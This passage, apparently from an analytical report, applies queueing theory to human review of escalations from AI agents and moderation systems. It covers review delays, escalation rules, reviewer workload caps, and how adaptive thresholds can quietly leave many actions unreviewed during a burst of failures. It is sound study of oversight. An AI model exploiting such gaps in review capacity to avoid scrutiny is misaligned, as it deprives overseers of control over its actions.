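Data on delays is harder to interpret, because most studies measure elapsed time. In He and colleagues' data, AI-written requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to merge. That interval includes time when the author was making changes or nobody was working on the request, so it can't be used as the service time in a queueing formula.

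LinearB's *AI in software development*, based on 8.1 million pull requests, reports that requests from agents wait 17.6 hours for a review to start, compared with 3.4 hours for requests written without AI, but that the review itself is then faster. The fivefold gap in waiting could come from overload, but it could equally come from reviewers taking their colleagues' work first, as in the earlier triage example. In that case, agents' requests would wait longer even on a team with time to spare.

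Yu and colleagues give some evidence on whether long waits make reviewers lenient. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code during 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's record, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and approvals rose from 30% to 37%. If congestion caused the extra approvals, requests that waited longer should have been approved more often. That association was weak enough to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.21). This test is weak, though, because the wait for one request only roughly indicates its reviewer's workload.

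A simple average can also mix requests that people reviewed with requests that nobody looked at. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests it studied were merged within six minutes of creation. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours, though some of those comments came from software.

### What a proper test would measure

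To test the models, an operator would need arrival times, review times, staffing, a record of cases that no person decided, and a measure of misses. Some of this data is public for each of these queues.

| Queue | Arrivals | Review time | Staffing | Cases no person decided | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts | Logged, unpublished | Logged, unpublished | Total hours in one example | Unpublished | Unpublished |
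| OpenAI alerts | Five-month total | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Claude Code prompts | Unpublished | Unpublished | One user per session | Share of sessions that bypass prompts | One test with planted commands |
| Software flaws | Totals on a few dates | Unpublished | Six firms, no headcount | Duplicates and unchecked reports | Unpublished |
| One company's code | Monthly counts | Elapsed time only | Number of reviewers | Share with no human review | Later reversals only |

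The arrival log should record when each escalation reached the queue, which agent sent it and what caused it. Exact times let the operator calculate the index of dispersion over minutes as well as days, and the causes show whether a burst had a single origin. Totals updated in batches, like those in the software-flaw ledger, can make a steady stream look like a burst.

Review time should run from when a reviewer opens a case to when they decide it. Facebook subtracted periods of inactivity, which it estimated from gaps in mouse and keyboard use. This estimate is imperfect because a reviewer who is thinking hard may not touch either. The log should also record how many cases were waiting when the reviewer opened each one. If reviews get shorter as that number rises, the fixed-rate assumption is wrong for that desk, and the operator can measure by how much.

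The operator needs to know how many reviewers are available at each moment. A list of names doesn't show this, because most code reviewers are developers who fit reviews around their own work. The operator also needs to record how every escalation ended, including time-outs, withdrawals, duplicates and cases that a user approved with a standing rule. Without those records, an overloaded desk can appear to be keeping up.

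With these records, the operator could fit a model to quiet weeks and use it to predict the waits in busy ones. Predicting new weeks is a much harder test than fitting old ones. If the real waits turned out shorter than the forecast, the operator could check the log of review times to see whether reviewers had hurried.

An operator can tell whether hurrying led to more misses only by planting errors in the queue. It would need about 140 planted errors in quiet periods and another 140 in busy ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the earlier example's rise in misses from 10% to 22%, at the usual 5% significance level. A desk with 500 escalations a shift could plant ten errors a shift, adding 2% to its load, and finish in 28 shifts if half of them fell in busy periods.

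Busy periods may also bring harder cases, just as crowded hospitals have sicker patients. One remedy is to vary the number of reviewers at random from shift to shift, so that busy and quiet periods have similar cases on average. Makhijani and colleagues warn that experiments on part of a desk are difficult because reviewers share queues, so a change for one group affects the others. The whole desk would therefore have to change together. Each reviewer should also see several planted actions at random points in both busy and quiet shifts, so that the operator can compare the same reviewer's performance in each.

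## Changing what gets escalated when the queue is long

A crowded hospital can turn some patients away or admit them later, and the operator of a review desk can do much the same with escalations. Fixed-rate models leave this out because they take the arrival rate as given.

### Diverting, postponing and adding capacity

| Hospital | Review desk | What happens to the case |
|---|---|---|
| Divert ambulances | Raise the risk score needed for escalation | Another hospital treats the patient, but nobody else reviews the action |
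| Postpone planned admissions | Pause low-priority agents | The work waits and comes back later |
| Open surge beds | Call in reserve reviewers | The case gets a place, if trained staff are available |

Suppose the five reviewers, who can clear 50 escalations an hour, receive 62.5. The operator could raise the escalation threshold so that 20 fewer arrive each hour, but over an eight-hour shift 160 actions would then go without human review. Pausing agents that produce 20 escalations an hour would reduce the load equally, but those 160 actions would still need review later. Adding two reviewers would raise capacity to 70 an hour and avoid both problems, if they could start at once. Surge capacity often takes longer to add. The Dutch planning model described earlier, for example, allows two days to open a room for infectious patients.

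### Lykouris and Weng's rule

Lykouris and Weng (2025) worked out when to send a case to human reviewers in content moderation. In their model, a machine decides whether to keep or remove each new post, and the decision takes effect immediately. If a person later reviews the post, they find out how harmful it is and reverse any mistake. A wrong decision therefore does damage for as long as it remains in effect.

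The rule has four steps:

1. The machine makes whichever decision has the lower expected loss. Call that loss r per minute.
2. It multiplies r by the post's lifetime ℓ, the number of minutes for which people will view it. The product rℓ is the expected loss if nobody reviews the post.
3. It escalates the post if β × rℓ ≥ Q, where Q is the number of posts of the same type already in the review queue.
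4. When a reviewer is free, the software picks the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, and hands over its oldest post.

Q is a proxy for the delay that one more case would cause, because by Little's law the total delay equals the queue length summed over time. The constant β converts expected loss into a number of waiting cases. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(Kℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime.

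With three types of post and a longest lifetime of 300 minutes, β = 1/√900 = 1/30. In this example, keeping a harmful post and removing a harmless one each cause a loss of one unit a minute.

| Post | Chance it is harmful | Machine's decision | Lifetime | rℓ | β × rℓ | Escalate if the number waiting is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Keep | 300 minutes | 150 | 5 | 5 or fewer |
| B | 40% | Keep | 75 minutes | 30 | 1 | 1 or none |
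| C | 95% | Remove | 300 minutes | 15 | 0.5 | None |

If two posts of each type are waiting, only the type A posts go to a reviewer. Type C posts are the most likely to be harmful, but the machine already removes them and is probably right, so a review would add little. The rule favors cases where the machine is likely to make a serious mistake, which are not always the most dangerous ones.

The rule also caps the queue at six posts of type A, two of type B and one of type C, however fast they arrive.

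### The guarantee when arrivals and staffing change

The rule needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing. To judge it, Lykouris and Weng compare it with an idealized planner who knows both in advance. The planner divides time into windows of at most w minutes and escalates no more cases in each window than the reviewers can handle in it. These cases then get reviewed with no delay at all. If the rule's expected total loss over T minutes is L(T), and the planner's is L*(w, T), then

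(L(T) − L*(w, T))/T ≲ w√(Kℓ_max) + K

where ≲ means that the bound ignores constant factors. The rule's average extra loss per minute therefore grows at most with the square root of the longest lifetime. Two simpler policies, escalating everything and escalating nothing, can do much worse. Suppose one case arrives every minute and the reviewers can handle one every two minutes. Both policies then have an extra loss proportional to the lifetime itself, either because the queue keeps growing or because the reviewers sit idle. A fixed threshold is no safer in the worst case, since every arrival might fall just below it.

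The square root can't be improved in general, but the bound is loose. With the constants from the proof, the bound for the three-post example is 63 units a minute with one-minute windows. This is useful because it is below 150 units a minute, the most that could be lost by leaving every post to the machine. With one-hour windows, the bound is over 1,800, so it gives no guarantee beyond that maximum.

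Lykouris and Weng's simulation is more encouraging. Reviewers could handle three-quarters of arriving cases most of the time, but only a sixth during regular periods of low staffing. The rule's average loss stayed close to that of the idealized planner. A policy that used the expected arrivals and staffing but not the actual queue did much worse.

### Learning only from the cases people review

So far r has been known for every type. In practice the machine has to estimate r from human reviews, and it gets no reviews of the cases it does not escalate. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which videos start to arrive after a long queue of text posts has formed. The text queue always stays longer than the video queue, so reviewers almost certainly never see a video. The machine keeps every video, although 95% are harmful. They propose sending some cases to review because their classification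 is uncertain, and reviewing these cases first.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a similar problem for a language model that answers questions. Their best policy sends an answer to an expert when

c(1 − h) > M(b)

Here c is the loss from a wrong answer, h is the chance that the answer is right given the model's confidence, and b is the number of cases waiting. M(b) is the loss from one more review, including the extra delay it causes later. Because h is unknown at first, the algorithm assumes the lowest value consistent with the reviews so far. It therefore sends more cases to experts early on and fewer once the model has a good record.

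Saketos and colleagues also compare their algorithm with an ideal policy subject to the same queue, which is a fairer comparison than Lykouris and Weng's. In tests on mathematics and medical questions, taking the queue into account helped only when experts were too slow to clear each question before the next one arrived. The tests used stored correct answers in place of people, and they assume in their model that experts never make mistakes.

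### Limits on reviewers' work

An operator can also limit the reviewers' work directly. *Flow-by-Flow* caps the hours that reviewers actually spend, for example at 100 a week for the whole team. If cases are harder than expected, reviewers finish fewer of them and carry the rest over to the next week.

The cap limits the reviewers' load but not the backlog. If 120 hours of work arrive each week and reviewers complete 100, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week, and after ten weeks a new case waits two weeks. To keep the backlog from growing indefinitely, the institution also has to restrict admission, for example by quotas or a lottery. If demand starts level with capacity and grows by 30% a year while capacity stays the same, reviewers can handle only 7% of it after ten years. Doubling the team would delay that shortage by 2.6 years.

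Under the proposal, managers would use their institution's own records to plot errors against daily workload, then cap the workload below the point where errors start to rise. This is sensible, but the records must include the errors that reviewers missed. A cap on hours also can't stop someone from hurrying through 100 hours of work, so the proposal includes regular audits with planted errors.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, proposes a separate maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. Its responses to overload, described earlier, don't include raising the escalation threshold. Automated policy may handle low-risk, reversible actions at any time, but high-impact or irreversible ones still need a human reviewer, even when the queue is long.

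The framework gives no figures for the limits, but its proposed tests with planted failures and past cases could help set them. For past cases with no known answer, people judge the cases with plenty of time, and the operator compares those judgments with decisions made under the normal load. The difference estimates what reviewers miss because of pressure. A limit may be worth having even when no queue forms, since in Turan's fatigue simulation escalating every action let through a greater number of dangerous ones than escalating about two-thirds.

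### Why a short queue may be bad news

The main objection to adaptive thresholds is that they shorten the queue by leaving more actions unreviewed, especially during a widespread failure. Suppose software escalates a case to the five reviewers only if fewer than five others are waiting, and otherwise leaves the decision to the machine. The table assumes Poisson arrivals and exponential review times with a mean of six minutes.

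| Cases an hour | Mean wait if all are escalated | Mean wait with the adaptive rule | Share left to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 4% |
| 49 | 57 minutes | 2 minutes | 11% |
| 62.5 | grows without limit | 3 minutes | 24% |
| 100 | grows without limit | 5 minutes | 50% |
| 200 | grows without limit | 6 minutes | 75% |

A manager who tracked only wait times would hardly notice the difference between a normal day and one with four times as many cases as the desk can handle. In the earlier burst, when 400 agents escalated after a supplier changed its invoice format, this rule would send fewer than 20 of the 400 escalations to a person.

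That may be acceptable if the machine is as reliable as usual, but a burst often means that it isn't. If the machine has misread all 400 invoices in the same way, its estimate of r is much too low, because it is based on a period when the machine made fewer mistakes. Because few of the cases get reviewed, the estimate improves slowly. Lykouris and Weng's rule also minimizes average loss, so it treats 400 copies of one mistake like 400 unrelated mistakes, even if together they could bankrupt the supplier.

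*Operating Imperfect AI* deals with part of this objection by letting the threshold depend on the machine's reliability as well as on the queue. A less reliable machine makes each review more valuable, which lowers the threshold, but it also means more cases will need review soon, which makes reviewers' time scarcer and raises the threshold. The paper proves that the threshold falls if the first effect is always at least as large as the second.

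In the paper's simulation, ten cases arrived each minute and the cost of the machine's errors sometimes doubled. A rule that responded only to the queue had a severe error rate of 4.65%. One that also responded to the machine's reliability had a rate of 2.54%, and its total cost was 4% lower. The best fixed threshold had a rate of 41%, but it is a weak comparison because it left the five reviewers idle nearly all the time. The paper gives the team's capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, but five reviewers at 1.2 each can handle only six. Arrivals exceed capacity either way. The simulation always supplied the software with information about when the machine had become less reliable, which a real operator would have to detect.

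No threshold can make up for having too few reviewers. *Operating Imperfect AI* defines a minimum safe workload, which is the average number of cases that people must review to keep the machine's errors within a set limit. If this workload exceeds the reviewers' capacity, either the queue grows indefinitely or the operator exceeds the error limit. Suppose the machine is faulty a tenth of the time, and the five reviewers must see 200 cases an hour during faults and 30 an hour otherwise. The average is 47, just below their capacity of 50, but a two-hour fault creates a backlog of 300 cases, which takes 15 hours to clear. If faults required 250 reviews an hour, the average would be 52 and the backlog would keep growing over time.

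### Pausing agents and protecting severe cases

One reply to the objection is to pause agents instead of letting their actions through. This still shortens the queue and nothing runs unreviewed, but work is lost, as with default denial at a time limit. Pausing also gives the operator time to look for a common cause. If someone fixes the invoice reader, most of the 400 agents can probably restart without a separate review of each action. If nobody finds a common cause, the 400 cases will still need review later.

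Pausing does not help once the harm has begun, as with a post that people are already reading. Like default denial, pausing is also dangerous if the agent's action would stop harm.

The other response is to reserve capacity for severe cases. Suppose four severe cases an hour arrive at the overloaded desk. If one reviewer handles only those, severe cases wait four minutes on average, and the other four reviewers can clear 40 ordinary cases an hour. If all five reviewers share the work but take severe cases first, severe cases wait 1.3 minutes on average and the desk clears 46 ordinary cases an hour. Priority works better because no reviewer sits idle while cases wait, which is also why one large ward is better than several small ones. Both arrangements depend on the software recognizing severe cases and escalating them however long the queue is, so a fault that makes it underestimate risk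 could defeat either one.

Reviewing a small random sample of the unescalated cases protects against that. Suppose reviewers check five an hour, a tenth of their capacity, and the operator pauses the agents if two or more of the five are wrong. If the machine's error rate jumps from 2% to 40%, this check has a 66% chance of stopping the agents within the first hour. At the normal 2%, it would raise a false alarm about once every 260 hours. These figures assume that errors are independent in normal times and that reviewers recognize the errors they see.

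### Which saturation predictions still apply

Delay no longer rises steeply near a utilization of 1 if the escalation rate falls sharply enough as the queue grows. In the table above, the mean wait at 49 cases an hour falls from 57 minutes to 2.

Only one part of the prediction about utilization above 1 still applies, which is that some cases get turned away. As with a time limit, the five reviewers must leave at least a fifth of the 62.5 cases an hour undecided, whatever the escalation rule. Either the machine decides those cases or the agents wait. Reviewers can reduce the share only by working faster, with the risk to quality that *Queue & AI* describes. The operator therefore needs to track how many cases would have gone to a person on a quiet day but didn't.

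Larger pools of reviewers still do better at a utilization below 1. At a utilization of 0.98, a desk with 50 reviewers, ten times as many cases and room for 50 to wait would leave about 1% of cases to the machine, compared with 11% for five reviewers. At 1.25, the larger desk would leave about 20% and the smaller one 24%, so pooling helps much less once the desk is overloaded. As before, pooling helps only if cases arrive largely independently of each other.
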